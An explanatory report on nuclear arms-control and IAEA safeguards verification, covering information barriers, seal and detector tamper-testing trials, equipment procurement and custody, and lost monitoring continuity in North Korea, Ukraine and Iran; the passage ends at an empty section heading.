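Vavrek and colleagues report that the treaty let the host examine inspector-supplied equipment for eight hours and partly disassemble it, with the inspectors present. Between inspections, the equipment stayed in a building the host controlled. The inspectors authenticated the equipment mostly by checking that the detectors responded to a calibration source, and did little or no testing of the counter's software for tampering.

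Both governments could accept this because the detector only counts neutrons, so it can reveal few secrets. A cheating host would want it to undercount. A calibration source quickly exposes a dead or insensitive detector, but not software that drops counts only during the inspection. The approval shows that two rivals can agree on a simple instrument, but it is weak evidence that the instrument would have withstood tampering.

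### Information barriers and the Trilateral Initiative

Measuring a warhead is harder because the readings are secret. The energies of its gamma rays, for example, can reveal the exact mix of isotopes in its plutonium. An information barrier takes such a measurement, compares it with an agreed threshold and shows only the result of the comparison, such as a green or red light.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to develop one together. They launched the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to study how the IAEA could verify material released from the two countries' weapons programs, as Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, describes. Their measuring system, AVNG, used neutron and gamma-ray detectors to check three things behind an information barrier:

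- whether the container held plutonium
- whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below a threshold, as it is in weapon-grade material
- whether the mass of plutonium was above a threshold

All three parties took part in the initial design. According to Smith's *AVNG*, the United States paid for the final system, and the Russian institute VNIIEF built and demonstrated it. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* counts the method among the project's most important results.

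Luke's account of the collaboration is more encouraging about joint design than about its speed. In the early years the American and Russian experts met twice a year, held monthly conference calls and could write to each other freely. Russia built the barrier in several layers, so that secrets would stay protected if one layer failed. But the work took so long that many of the staff changed, which caused further delays.

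The initiative ended in 2002. *Verification Is Possible* attributes this to changing politics rather than technical failure, and reports that the 2009 demonstration satisfied American and Russian security forces. The demonstration is better evidence for certification than for authentication. The Americans' main assurance that AVNG gave true results came from joint measurements on plutonium standards, which Luke calls less than ideal. A machine with a hidden switch could measure the standards correctly and still accept a fake.

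### The UK-Norway exercises

In 2007 Britain and Norway began the first joint project on warhead verification between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. For an exercise in June 2009 they swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", which was dismantling a nuclear bomb, and Britain played the inspecting state, "Luvania". The "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The two countries' paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the equipment and what went wrong with it.

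The two countries designed an information barrier together, and each built a prototype. The barrier consisted of a germanium gamma-ray detector and a battery-powered box of ordinary electronic parts in separate modules. Before a measurement, the host could swap any module at the inspectors' request, and the inspectors could take the old one away to check. After the measurement, they could check everything except the module that had processed the secret data. It gave the correct result all four times they used it.

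Torland supplied all the equipment used inside the high-security area, and its staff made the measurements and attached the seals while the inspectors watched. To stop Torland from swapping seals, the inspectors put a dab of glue and glitter on each one shortly before use. They photographed the glitter, took the pictures back to their own office and used their own software to flick between the old and new pictures, so that any change would stand out.

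The glitter comparison worked well, but some seals peeled off painted walls and others were in places too awkward to photograph. The inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal, and attaching and checking so many seals took a lot of time. The hosts had covered some of the dismantling tools with sheets to protect secrets. Nobody could seal these tools because the staff needed them, and a sheet could have hidden a container for smuggling material out. The hosts' controls also failed at times, when the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and some had a chance to take measurements unsupervised.

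Both teams nevertheless reported high confidence that they had met their obligations. Luvania agreed that the declared objects had moved through the dismantling process, and Torland agreed that it had lost no secrets. But the teams had only simulated the authentication and certification of most equipment. They also could not show that the object was a real bomb, which specialists call the initialization problem. Seals would not reveal a fake that was already in the container when the inspectors first saw it.

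A later exercise, in December 2010, went worse for the inspectors. This time Norway inspected a British site, and the organizers told the hosts to put security first and volunteer no information. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts would not discuss how the weapon container was built. The inspectors therefore could not judge whether a seal on it would show that it had been opened. They knew too little about the room to rule out a false measurement, and they left without a suitable inspection plan.

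The information barrier improved in the following years, and in 2012 the team tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on samples of real plutonium, each on the order of hundreds of grams. They wrote its software twice, in the programming language Ada and in assembly code, which is closer to the machine's own instructions, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. They still called the device a research tool and expected it to be difficult to use in a real inspection.

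### Letterpress and other multinational trials

Britain and the United States ran their own exercise in 2010 and 2011, playing the fictional countries Avalonia and Tachonia. Before a visit to verify the dismantling of a warhead, they negotiated which measuring equipment and seals to allow (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). Norway and Sweden then joined them to form a four-country group, the Quad.

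The Quad held its first exercise, Letterpress, in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons storage base in England. The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) describes two years of preparation. Players followed mock warheads from when they left deployment until they arrived for dismantling. They tested ways to keep track of the warheads in storage and on the road, and to check that the host had declared everything at the site. Smartt and Marleau (2016) had listed seals and other custody equipment that the organizers could choose from.

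Letterpress showed that two states with nuclear weapons and two without could rehearse an inspection together. Vavrek and colleagues point out that it focused more on verification than on authentication, so it is weaker evidence about whether the equipment was trustworthy. The Quad turned to that problem in June 2022 with a demonstration at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The demonstration explored how the host's certification affects the inspector's trust in the data.

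### Simpler and older electronics

An information barrier is easier to trust if people can examine the parts it is built from. A modern chip has millions of components with features around 50 nanometers across, too small for X-ray imaging to show whether someone has added a hidden circuit. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose circuits are much larger, but those still run software that both sides have to check.

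Kowitt and colleagues used no software. Their circuit has about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and common transistors, each roughly a centimeter in size. Examiners can X-ray each part or cut it open. Only 15 of the parts handle the raw signal that might contain secrets.

The circuit counts neutrons that have passed through an object. Fast neutrons reach the detector before slow ones, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive in two agreed periods after each pulse. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that would arrive in the first period, from 54 to 58 microseconds, but not many of those that would arrive in the second, from 95 to 105 microseconds. The ratio of the first count rate to the second therefore falls as the amount of uranium-235 in the neutrons' path increases. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482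 for depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard deviations.

That was an easy comparison between simple flat plates at opposite extremes of enrichment. The neutron source was unstable, and the result comes from the two days when it ran steadily. The team has not yet tested plutonium or a fake with a misleading shape. They also acknowledge that someone could tamper with a part in the factory or during shipping, and that the detector, power supply and cables need their own authentication.

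### Encryption without a trusted computer

With a conventional information barrier, the host must control the detector and the stored reference data to protect its secrets. When the inspector loses that much control, "it becomes difficult to trust its authenticity", Peter Marleau of Sandia told R&D World. Some researchers therefore scramble the information physically before it reaches any electronics.

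*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes sending a neutron beam through a weapon component and a metal filter. The host makes the filter and keeps its composition secret. If the beam loses as many neutrons as it would in 50 millimeters of metal, the inspector cannot tell whether the component accounts for 30 millimeters and the filter for 20, or the component for 40 and the filter for 10.

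The inspector measures a genuine component first, then replaces it with the one to be checked and leaves the filter in place. If the two components are identical, the readings should match. The inspector then turns both components to a random angle and repeats the comparison with a new filter, because reusing the first filter could let the inspector work out their shape.

Engel and Danagoulian had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum and tungsten to represent its two main isotopes. Measurements of about five minutes per object clearly distinguished a 90:10 mixture from a 50:50 one. A metal box designed to look like the genuine cylinder from the front passed the first comparison but failed when they turned it by 45 and 90 degrees.

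The host no longer needs a computer to hide the data, but the inspector still has to trust the detector and the genuine component. Engel and Danagoulian propose taking that component from a weapon picked at random during an unannounced visit to a missile base and moving it under joint guard with tamper-indicating seals. If the host defeated the seals and substituted a fake, any identical fake would then match it.

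Kowitt and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2026 by adding an enriched uranium foil to their beam as a filter.

### Testing a returned machine for tampering

Vavrek and colleagues studied fuzz testing, which feeds a system random inputs, as a way to detect whether a host had altered a radiation detector while it was out of the inspector's hands. Before handing over the detector, the inspector measures a radioactive source 100 times, each time with different random settings. When the detector comes back, the inspector repeats the 100 measurements with the same settings and compares each pair.

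Repeated measurements of a radioactive source differ by chance, so the comparison has to allow for this. The score is the average of (*a* − *b*)²/(*a* + *b*) over the detector's 1,024 energy channels, where *a* and *b* are the two counts in a channel. It should be close to 1 if the measurements differ only by chance, and higher if someone has altered the detector.

The team wrote two attacks to test the method. In one, the host removes a tenth of a weapon's nuclear material and installs software that adds 10 percent to the counts between 2 and 3 p.m. on the day of the inspection. The random settings included clock times between 1 and 4 p.m., so some repeat measurements triggered the software. Of the 100 comparisons, 38 exceeded the alarm threshold of 2, while none did with an untampered detector.

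The other attack adjusted the data whenever the total count differed from what the host expected. Random changes to the detector's pulse width and amplification triggered this attack, and 70 of the 100 comparisons exceeded a threshold of 4. The untampered detector also produced one apparent false alarm, on its first measurement.

These are good results against two attacks that the testers designed. A narrower trigger would be harder to detect. If the first attack had worked for only one minute of the three hours, 100 random clock times would have had about a 43 percent chance of including that minute. Software that acted only when it detected plutonium would have stayed inactive during the tests, which used a cesium source. Even though the team ran each pair of tests in the same place within a few hours, it had to raise the threshold for the second attack, probably because the detector's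 response drifted. A treaty inspection could involve weeks of storage and a trip abroad. The method may be of little use for information barriers, which give too little output to compare.

### The charge of "security theater"

Johnston and Warner's 2010 criticism covered information barriers as well as seals. They use "security theater" to mean measures that look secure but do little to stop a malicious adversary. They accept that theater is useful in arms control because it is easy to negotiate, gives leaders a photo opportunity, and gets inspectors into nuclear sites, where they can learn a lot from looking around and talking to staff. It does harm when people mistake it for security or prefer it to the real thing.

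They list 25 warning signs. These include a rush to get something into the field, developers who are proud of their device and call it nearly impossible to defeat, vague instructions for using it, and the absence of any hostile tester. They then judge how many signs apply to different measures:

| Measure | Signs that typically apply | Further signs that sometimes apply |
|---|---|---|
| Seals | 64% | 24% |
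| Information barriers | 68% | 20% |
| Rule that two people must be present | 24% | 20% |

An information barrier has to work reliably, keep secrets, and convince inspectors even if the host builds and operates it. Johnston and Warner think engineers can solve the first two problems but perhaps not the third. They complain that researchers have concentrated on the first two, and that work on the third has focused on software, encryption and hidden switches, which they do not consider the most likely routes of attack. They want skeptics to test a device early and someone other than its developers to decide whether to deploy it.

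The percentages are opinions, since Johnston and Warner chose and scored the signs themselves. One sign, an extremely difficult security task, is present in any warhead inspection, however good the equipment. But the trials support part of the charge, because the 2009 exercise only acted out the authentication of most equipment, and New START's inspectors barely tested their detectors' software for tampering.

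Norway and the United Kingdom argued in 2015 that a verification system can combine many elements, each weak by itself, into something that all parties accept. In their 2009 exercise, both teams noticed chances for the host to cheat, but these arose unpredictably and were unlikely to recur. A host could not have planned to use them and would have risked exposure by improvising. IPNDV, a partnership of more than 25 states, held an exercise whose participants also concluded that existing seals, information barriers and procedures offer a path toward verifying disarmament.

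Johnston and Warner anticipated this reply, because reliance on multiple layers is one of their 25 signs. The disagreement is about whether one trick can defeat several layers at once. Four layers that each have a 50 percent chance of catching an attempt to cheat will together catch about 94 percent of attempts if they fail independently, but only half if the same trick defeats all four. In the 2009 exercise the host supplied the seals, the detectors and the staff who used them, so those layers could easily have failed together. But the inspectors supplied the glitter and the comparison software, and a host who swapped a seal would still have had to copy the glitter.

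## Who designs, buys and owns IAEA equipment

The IAEA can buy its own equipment, but it relies on the governments it inspects to develop much of it. When the United States and Russia inspect each other, they have to agree on who builds each instrument. At the end of June 2025, the IAEA's safeguards department had about 55,600 active items on its equipment register, at headquarters and in 59 states. According to the IAEA, they had cost more than €259 million, or about €4,700 each on average.

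Most of what outsiders know about who designs, buys and owns IAEA equipment comes from reports by the agency and by laboratories that work for it. These reports describe procedures, dates and budgets well, but give much weaker evidence about whether the procedures catch a compromised device.

### From a stated need to a retired instrument

The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but the agency wrote in January 2026 that developing new equipment "depends heavily" on outside help. Most of that help comes through support programs, in which a government offers money, experts, research, equipment or access to its nuclear plants. Twenty-three states and the European Commission run such programs. In the year to June 2025 they worked on 281 tasks, guided by a list of needs that the agency updates every two years.

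Haddal and colleagues follow an instrument through requirements, design, manufacture, testing, vulnerability review, authorization, delivery, use and retirement. The order is looser in practice, because prototypes go to working plants for trials and come back for changes. One recent example is a partly autonomous robot that checks spent fuel by the faint glow the fuel gives off under water. Sweden and Finland supported trials at nuclear facilities, Australia's program developed software to help the robot work by itself, and the IAEA then authorized the robot for inspections.

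For the vulnerability review, independent specialists look for ways to defeat the device. They work through a different support program from the one that developed it, so if Germany's program develops a camera, another program's specialists review it.

Before it authorizes a device, the agency confirms that:

- the device meets the users' requirements
- specialists have assessed its vulnerabilities, data security, ease of use and expected reliability
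- the instructions are ready
- somebody has worked out what training inspectors need

This often takes several years. Authorization can also be limited to particular places. By mid-2025 the agency had authorized software that recognizes objects in surveillance pictures for use at seven facilities in Canada, and had validated it for one in Japan.

The agency then buys the equipment or receives it as a gift. It awarded a production contract for a new handheld gamma-ray detector, and Germany's program supplied the software. The US program handed over a finished system for measuring uranium cylinders at enrichment plants. Installation costs can require separate negotiations. In 2025 the agency and Canada were still discussing the costs of new equipment at some Canadian reactors and fuel stores.

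Every year the agency reviews what its equipment costs and how long it should last. It expects replacing its current equipment to require more money from the late 2020s than it has received in the past. If we assume, for illustration, that the average item lasts ten years, replacing everything on the register at the original prices would cost about €26 million a year.

### Replacing the metal cap

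The IAEA had wanted a better passive seal for many years before it asked the public for ideas. On June 23, 2020, it posted its requirements on the United Nations' procurement website, according to Smartt and colleagues. Individuals and companies had until July 27, about five weeks, to send a written proposal, according to the IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future*. The agency said it might ask for prototypes later. It wanted to know whether new materials could make tampering more obvious, and whether an inspector could check a seal on site without breaking it.

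The agency could not buy an existing product because, according to White and colleagues, commercial loop seals do not meet its roughly 40 requirements. These include an identity that nobody can copy and a wire that nobody can remove and replace without detection.

The IAEA developed the resulting seal through what it calls an "internal IAEA design and development project", which was still going on in 2021. Inspectors can check the seal in place by comparing photographs. The agency demonstrated it at its General Conference in 2022, about two years after the call for ideas, and produced some for a pilot. Wagman wrote that the seal would eventually replace every metal cap.

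Because the agency designed the seal itself, it did not have to wait for a laboratory whose government had other priorities. However, it also wrote the requirements, authorized the seal and became its main user, which makes an independent vulnerability assessment more important than usual. The agency says it requires one for every sealing system, but the result for this seal is not public.

Sandia's Puck, a seal that turns black when air gets in, began as a parallel effort to meet the same requirements. Having both could help if someone defeats the IAEA's seal, because a replacement that works on a different principle would already be partly developed.

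### Who holds the keys and who may open the box

A plant operator, the national authority and the IAEA may all need the same measurement. For example, the operator needs to know how much material is in a tank, and the other two need to check the amount. The standard safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. Installing three sets of cameras in one room would also require three sets of cables and maintenance visits.

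Sharing began earliest in Europe, where Euratom has its own inspectors. The IAEA's *Safeguards in the European Union* describes some inspections that Euratom staff carried out while IAEA staff observed, and others that the two carried out as a joint team. State and regional authorities now supply some of the cameras they share with the IAEA and help maintain them.

The table shows how control can work under each form of ownership. The details vary with the device and the agreement.

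| Owner | Who holds the keys | Who may open the box | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | The IAEA controls the secret keys, which may never leave the device. | IAEA staff, or technicians working under its arrangements | The box stands in the host's building. |
| IAEA and another inspectorate, or either one | With public-key signatures, the device keeps the private key and both partners can check the data. | Both partners control access through seals. | One partner may be the inspected state's own authority. |
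| Plant operator | The IAEA controls the key for its own copy of the data. | The operator may open the sensor, but not the IAEA's sealed branch. | The operator could alter the signal before it reaches the branch. |

The type of key matters most when the partner is a national authority, because a shared secret key would let the inspected state forge data that looked genuine to the IAEA.

The head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve each joint-use arrangement. The equipment also needs a second vulnerability analysis, because a camera that was secure when one organization controlled it may not be secure when two do. The equipment stays under IAEA seals or common seals. With a common seal, neither partner should be able to open the equipment without the other finding out. If the equipment does not meet a requirement, the partners must agree on extra measures to compensate. The agency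 wants to join the discussion while the plant and its instruments are still being designed, when changes are easier for the partner to accept.

The IAEA has the least control over equipment that the operator owns. Suppose a plant's pressure sensor sends its signal down a cable, and a sealed IAEA box on the cable copies and signs each reading. If the operator recalibrates the sensor to read 10 percent low, the box will sign the low readings. The agency can guard against this by sealing the cable's conduit, testing the sensor against a known standard or comparing it with an instrument of its own. Each of these measures reduces the savings from sharing equipment.

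### Letting operators handle the seals

Even when the IAEA owns a seal, an IAEA inspector does not always have to attach it. *Application or removal of safeguards seals by facility operators* (1990), a Sandia paper, considered shipments of nuclear material between two plants. If a shipment traveled under an electronic seal that recorded when it was removed, an inspector might not have to be present when the shipment arrived.

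According to another Sandia study, *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), the agency has allowed operators to apply a seal or remove it, but not both. If the operator applies the seal, an inspector can examine it on the container at the destination. If an inspector applies it, the agency knows what it was attached to at the start of the journey. When the operator does both, no one from the agency sees the seal on the container, so the operator could have attached it to something else even if its log shows no tampering.

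The IAEA sounds more permissive in its 2016 explanation of electronic seals, since it lets operators attach and detach them, but the two accounts probably describe different situations. A storeroom doesn't move, so an inspector can return, read the seal on the door and remeasure the contents if the log looks wrong.

Applying the existing rule to Sweden's planned repository for spent reactor fuel would take a lot of inspectors' time. One plant will pack the fuel into canisters, and transport casks will carry them to the repository about once a day for several decades. Somebody has to seal each cask before it leaves, then check and remove the seal when it arrives. Under the rule, inspectors would have to be present continuously at one end or the other. One inspector working 250 days a year on this single route would be equivalent to about 1.7 percent of the whole agency's days in the field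 in 2023.

A mistake is also unusually serious, because nobody can measure a canister's contents again once it is underground. The 2017 study therefore asks whether designers could make a seal reliable enough for operators to apply, verify and remove themselves, and suggests that such a seal would save inspectors time in many other places.

A better seal alone would probably not be enough, because a seal cannot show what its loop went around. The agency would also need independent evidence of which cask had the seal and where the cask went, for example from cameras at both ends and a tracker on the cask. In January 2026 it listed tracking and monitoring transport casks without an inspector among its 17 highest priorities for outside support, so the problem was still unsolved. The agency has some time to solve it in Sweden, where construction of the packing plant should begin in 2028. Finland's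 plant is much further along, and in 2025 the agency expected it to start operating by early 2026.

### Dependence on a few suppliers and governments

A government that helps to develop a seal learns how it works, and inspectors may later use that seal in the same country. The states with support programs include the United States, Russia, China, Germany, Japan and Canada, all of which have nuclear facilities. If a second program reviews the seal, another country has a chance to find a weakness. But the review also gives another government detailed knowledge of the seal, and a laboratory that found a flaw could report it to its own government instead of the IAEA. Hiding a flaw would be riskier if two rival states reviewed the seal, because either might report what the other had hidden.

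The IAEA also depends on donors for money, and they can choose which projects to support. The agency wants some donors to commit to funding particular areas long term, and is exploring a fund that could accept contributions from private companies. More donors would make the agency less vulnerable to one government's budget cuts. But companies also have their own interests, especially if they operate nuclear plants or sell equipment.

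The commercial market is small, and Smartt and colleagues also find that the agency's requirements go beyond what commercial products meet. If the agency bought 16,000 seals a year at a hypothetical price of €20 each, the manufacturer would earn €320,000 before costs, which would hardly pay for a team of engineers to develop a seal and keep improving it. A specialized product may also have only one manufacturer, as the end of support for the agency's VACOSS seal suggests.

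The agency favors ordinary commercial parts where it can because they are cheaper and easier to replace. Haddal and colleagues warn that these parts can introduce information-security risks. But specialized orders are also risky, because everyone in the supply chain learns who the customer is, and someone who wants to sabotage safeguards cameras then knows which factory to target.

Long service lives make all these problems worse. A device may take years to authorize and then stay in use for another ten, while methods of attack keep improving. Haddal and colleagues recommend repeating the vulnerability review after every modification, but better methods of attack can also make an unchanged device easier to defeat. The agency's 2026 priorities include evaluating weaknesses that new technology creates in unattended systems. Its asset planning should also give earlier warning of aging equipment,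 but the warning will help only if somebody pays for the replacements.

### Insiders and compromised equipment

An agency employee could leak a key, take unused seals or alter the records that inspectors use to recognize them. Johnston (2014) wrote in *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific, viable solutions* that the IAEA did "no meaningful background checks" on its employees and inspectors, so an insider might defeat even well-designed equipment. He gave no example, but tampering by an insider would be hard to discover, so the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance.

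The agency's published security measures mostly limit what each person can access. Staff see confidential information only if they need it for their work, and the most sensitive data is kept on a network with no connection to the internet. The agency also trains its staff in security and was upgrading the door controls, alarms and cameras at its own offices in 2025. In Tokyo, inspectors use a self-service kiosk to record who has custody of each piece of equipment. These measures would make theft harder and easier to trace, but they help least against someone with authorized access, and they do not address Johnston's point about vetting.

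Dividing the work also offers protection, because a storeroom clerk who stole a blank metal cap would still need either an accomplice with access to the records in Vienna or a very good copy of another cap's scratches.

Outsiders can tamper with equipment before the agency receives it, or whenever it changes hands later. Haddal and colleagues suggest precautions for each stage:

| Stage | What an adversary might do | Suggested precaution |
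|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Persuade an insider to request a feature that makes an attack easier | Leave out unnecessary connections, such as Bluetooth and USB |
| Design and manufacture | Change the drawings or code, or supply a compromised part | Keep design computers off the internet, audit factories and vet subcontractors |
| Delivery | Intercept the package, for example at customs | Collect it from the manufacturer or use a trusted carrier |
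| Use | Alter the instrument on a journey or during a repair | Keep it in custody, even in a hotel, and avoid sending it back to the seller |
| Retirement | Study a discarded instrument and learn whether anyone noticed earlier tampering | Erase the data and keep custody until the instrument has been destroyed |

These are general recommendations from Sandia, which develops safeguards equipment, and not a record of what the agency does. Haddal and colleagues did not examine a particular instrument or report a compromised one. Their recommendations also assume that the agency can pay for audits and controlled deliveries, which is harder for it, with its strained budget, than for a weapons laboratory.

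They also suggest using different systems to check the same activity. As with cameras and radiation sensors, this helps less if the systems share a weakness, such as the same compromised chip or the same employee managing their keys.

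## When monitoring is interrupted: losing and recovering continuity of knowledge

Careful custody makes it harder to compromise a seal or camera, but a forklift accident, a power cut or a government's actions can still interrupt monitoring. Evidence about such interruptions comes from a small number of cases, mostly described by the IAEA and by governments with a stake in the dispute.

### After a broken seal or a gap in the pictures

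The safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) warns that an irregularity in a seal or camera record does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material. Only measuring the material finally settles the question. Measurement is also the most expensive check, so it makes sense to try cheaper ones first. Suppose an inspector finds a cut wire on the door of a plutonium store:

1. **Look for an innocent cause.** Staff may have broken the seal by accident or in an emergency. The state is supposed to notify the agency by the fastest means available, so an explanation sent the same day is more believable than one offered after the inspector has found the wire.
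2. **Consult the second system.** A camera facing the door may show a trolley catching the wire, or two people carrying something out.
3. **Question the operator.** The inspector compares the answers with work orders, entry logs and radiation records.
4. **Measure again.** If doubt remains, inspectors count every container and measure a sample. A new seal can freeze the contents until the instruments arrive.
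5. **Report.** If everything matches, continuity of knowledge starts again from the new measurement. If it doesn't, or the state refuses access, the agency's Board of Governors can report the state to the UN Security Council.

A gap in the pictures calls for the same steps, but its length matters. If removing a cask takes at least 40 minutes, a whole removal cannot happen within a 10-minute gap. Nightly reports on equipment condition help keep gaps short. The agency aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, so a camera that fails unnoticed for six weeks can by itself cause the agency to miss that target.

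The last step is partly political. A former IAEA official and a former US diplomat told CNN that the agency sometimes played down problems in Iran, in part to avoid confrontation (*Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked*, 2026).

### Why a second device saves work

The agency normally uses two containment or surveillance devices for material that is difficult to re-measure. Suppose it has 1,000 sealed containers, and each seal has a 2 percent chance of breaking by accident in a year. With one seal on each container, inspectors would have to re-measure about 20 containers a year. With two seals that fail independently, they would have to re-measure only about two containers every five years.

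The saving depends on accepting a container when one of its seals is still intact. If inspectors required both seals to be intact, adding the second seal would nearly double their work, to about 40 containers a year. But under the one-seal rule, a host that knows how to defeat only one of the two designs could cheat by breaking the other seal and claiming it was an accident. Inspectors therefore need to examine the surviving seal more closely than usual, and to be suspicious if accidents keep happening to the same design.

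Using two devices also doesn't save inspectors any work if one event disables both. For example, a bomb that collapses a storage tunnel destroys both the seals and the cameras.

### How many items to measure again

Inspectors rarely need to measure everything. Suppose a store holds *N* containers, and the loss of *d* of them would matter. Inspectors choose *n* containers at random. Any one empty container has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the sample, so all *d* escape with a chance of about (1 − *n*/*N*) multiplied by itself *d* times. Setting this equal to *b*, the accepted chance of missing the loss, gives

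*n* = *N* × (1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

The value of *d* is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb, divided by the average amount in a container and rounded up. *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a Los Alamos training guide (Geist, 2017), gives the significant quantity as 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.

If a store has 100 cans with 0.8 kilograms of plutonium in each, a cheat would have to empty ten to collect 8 kilograms. With *N* = 100, *d* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, the formula gives 20.6, so inspectors must check 21 cans. With 2 kilograms in each can, *d* falls to 4 and the number to check rises to 44. With 8 kilograms in each, one can is enough, so *d* is 1 and inspectors must check 90.

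The formula is an approximation, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. It treats the empty cans as if each escaped the sample independently. An exact calculation for the first example shows that 20 cans would be enough, so the approximation requires one extra measurement.

Geist's figures also show how much work seals save. The agency wants a 90 percent chance of detecting a loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a 50 percent chance for less sensitive material such as reactor fuel. When inspectors check seals on the less sensitive material, it accepts 20 percent. In one of Geist's examples, a power plant has 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. A cheat would need 15 assemblies, so inspectors measure five to meet the 50 percent target. If each assembly had its own seal, the same formula at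 20 percent would require checking only two seals.

A sample of cans can be misleading. A host could collect 8 kilograms of plutonium by taking 80 grams from each of 100 cans, leaving none empty. Every can would then pass a quick test for the presence of plutonium, so inspectors also need to measure some cans more precisely. A host might also carry full cans from one room to the next ahead of the inspectors, who can prevent this by sealing each room or can as they finish with it.

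Dividing a store into separately sealed sections limits how much material is in doubt when one seal is broken. If ten seals each closed off ten of the plutonium cans, inspectors could respond to a broken seal by measuring all ten cans behind it, which is less than half the work of sampling the whole store.

### Some gaps cannot be filled

Inspectors can make up for a gap in monitoring by measuring the material again, if it is still there. If a store held 80 kilograms of plutonium before a camera failed and holds 80 kilograms afterwards, the missing pictures hardly matter.

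Counting equipment after a gap in monitoring cannot establish what happened during the gap, such as how many machines a workshop made. Suppose a workshop could make up to ten centrifuges a day and went unmonitored for 500 days. It could have made anywhere from none to 5,000. If the host shows inspectors 1,000 new machines, they can count those but cannot rule out another 2,000 in a warehouse elsewhere. Purchase records, leftover metal and interviews could narrow the range, but the host controls most of that evidence.

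Uranium can pose this kind of problem too. If the host moves it to an undeclared place, inspectors know how much is missing but not where to measure. If the host enriches it further, the old measurements no longer describe it. Recovery therefore gets harder the longer the interruption lasts.

Recordings can sometimes fill a gap later if the instruments kept running and the host hands over complete, authenticated data. Until the host does so, the agency cannot use the recordings to verify what happened during the gap.

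### North Korea, Ukraine and Iran compared

| Interruption | How the agency learned of it | What inspectors could measure again | What was hardest to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2002 | North Korea announced its plans, and inspectors were on site | Spent fuel, until North Korea reprocessed it | How much plutonium North Korea extracted |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Data stopped arriving in Vienna | Fuel at the plants, once inspectors could visit | Any period that the instruments failed to record |
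| Iran, 2005 and 2006 | Iran gave notice, and inspectors were present | Uranium and equipment at the declared sites | Little at those sites, while access continued |
| Iran, 2022 | Iran gave notice | Declared uranium | How many centrifuges Iran made |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Israel and the United States attacked openly | Uranium that survived and that inspectors can find | Centrifuge production, undeclared movements and losses under rubble |

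In December 2002 North Korea cut the agency's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, where about 8,000 spent fuel rods lay in storage. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The seals and cameras had served their purpose, since the agency knew that monitoring had ended. But neither the equipment nor the agency could stop North Korea from reprocessing the rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. After that, inspectors could no longer re-establish the old inventory by visiting the storage pond.

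In Ukraine the host government kept cooperating, but Russian troops occupied the Chernobyl site and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant early in 2022. In March the agency lost the data links from its monitoring systems at both. The cameras can store pictures and send them later, so a broken link does not necessarily mean a lost record. The agency restored the connections and sent inspectors, although the link from Zaporizhzhia failed again for about two weeks that spring. Fuel assemblies are also much easier to account for than centrifuge parts, because they are large, numbered and dangerously radioactive after use.

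Iran's early removals of seals were orderly by comparison. Iran had agreed to suspend work on enrichment while it negotiated with European governments. In August 2005 it removed seals at its uranium conversion plant in Isfahan, and in January 2006 it removed more at Natanz and other enrichment-related sites. Inspectors were present both times and could continue to visit, so they could still account for the declared uranium after the machines restarted. Iran resumed the work openly, and the dispute was over whether it should.

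### Iran's missing record of centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed the IAEA to monitor much more than uranium, including workshops that made centrifuge parts. According to CNN, Iran kept to the deal's access rules until mid-2019, a year after the United States withdrew. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring measures. Some cameras kept recording, but Iran would not give the agency the images.

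Cameras can take over from seals when sealed equipment is put into use, as happened in Iran in April 2022. Iran had moved centrifuge-making equipment from Karaj to a new workshop at Natanz. According to Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, agency seals stayed on the machines until staff had installed cameras there. The agency then removed the seals. On April 13, the day after the cameras were ready, Iran told the agency that the machines would start that day. Iran's envoy said the agency would not see the footage until Iran returned to full compliance with the nuclear deal.

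Two months later, Iran removed cameras from the workshops and other sites. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022) reported that Iran also removed the online enrichment monitor and a flowmeter at Natanz. Iran removed the equipment openly, and IAEA head Rafael Grossi announced that inspectors would accompany the removal, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

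The Iran Primer's *Part 3* reports that Grossi warned that the agency had only three or four weeks before it would lose continuity of knowledge, and that Iran could make new centrifuges and send them to unknown places. The agency later began to reinstall cameras, but new cameras can record only from the day they start. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Begins to Reinstall Cameras in Iran*, Grossi was concerned that the gap in recordings would make it hard to establish how many centrifuge parts already existed.

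That starting figure, or baseline, matters for any future agreement. Grossi, quoted by Crisis Group, said nobody can enter an agreement "without knowing what your baseline is". Without one, if a new deal allowed Iran 5,000 centrifuges and inspectors counted 5,000, they would not know whether others were hidden elsewhere.

### Iran since the attacks of June 2025

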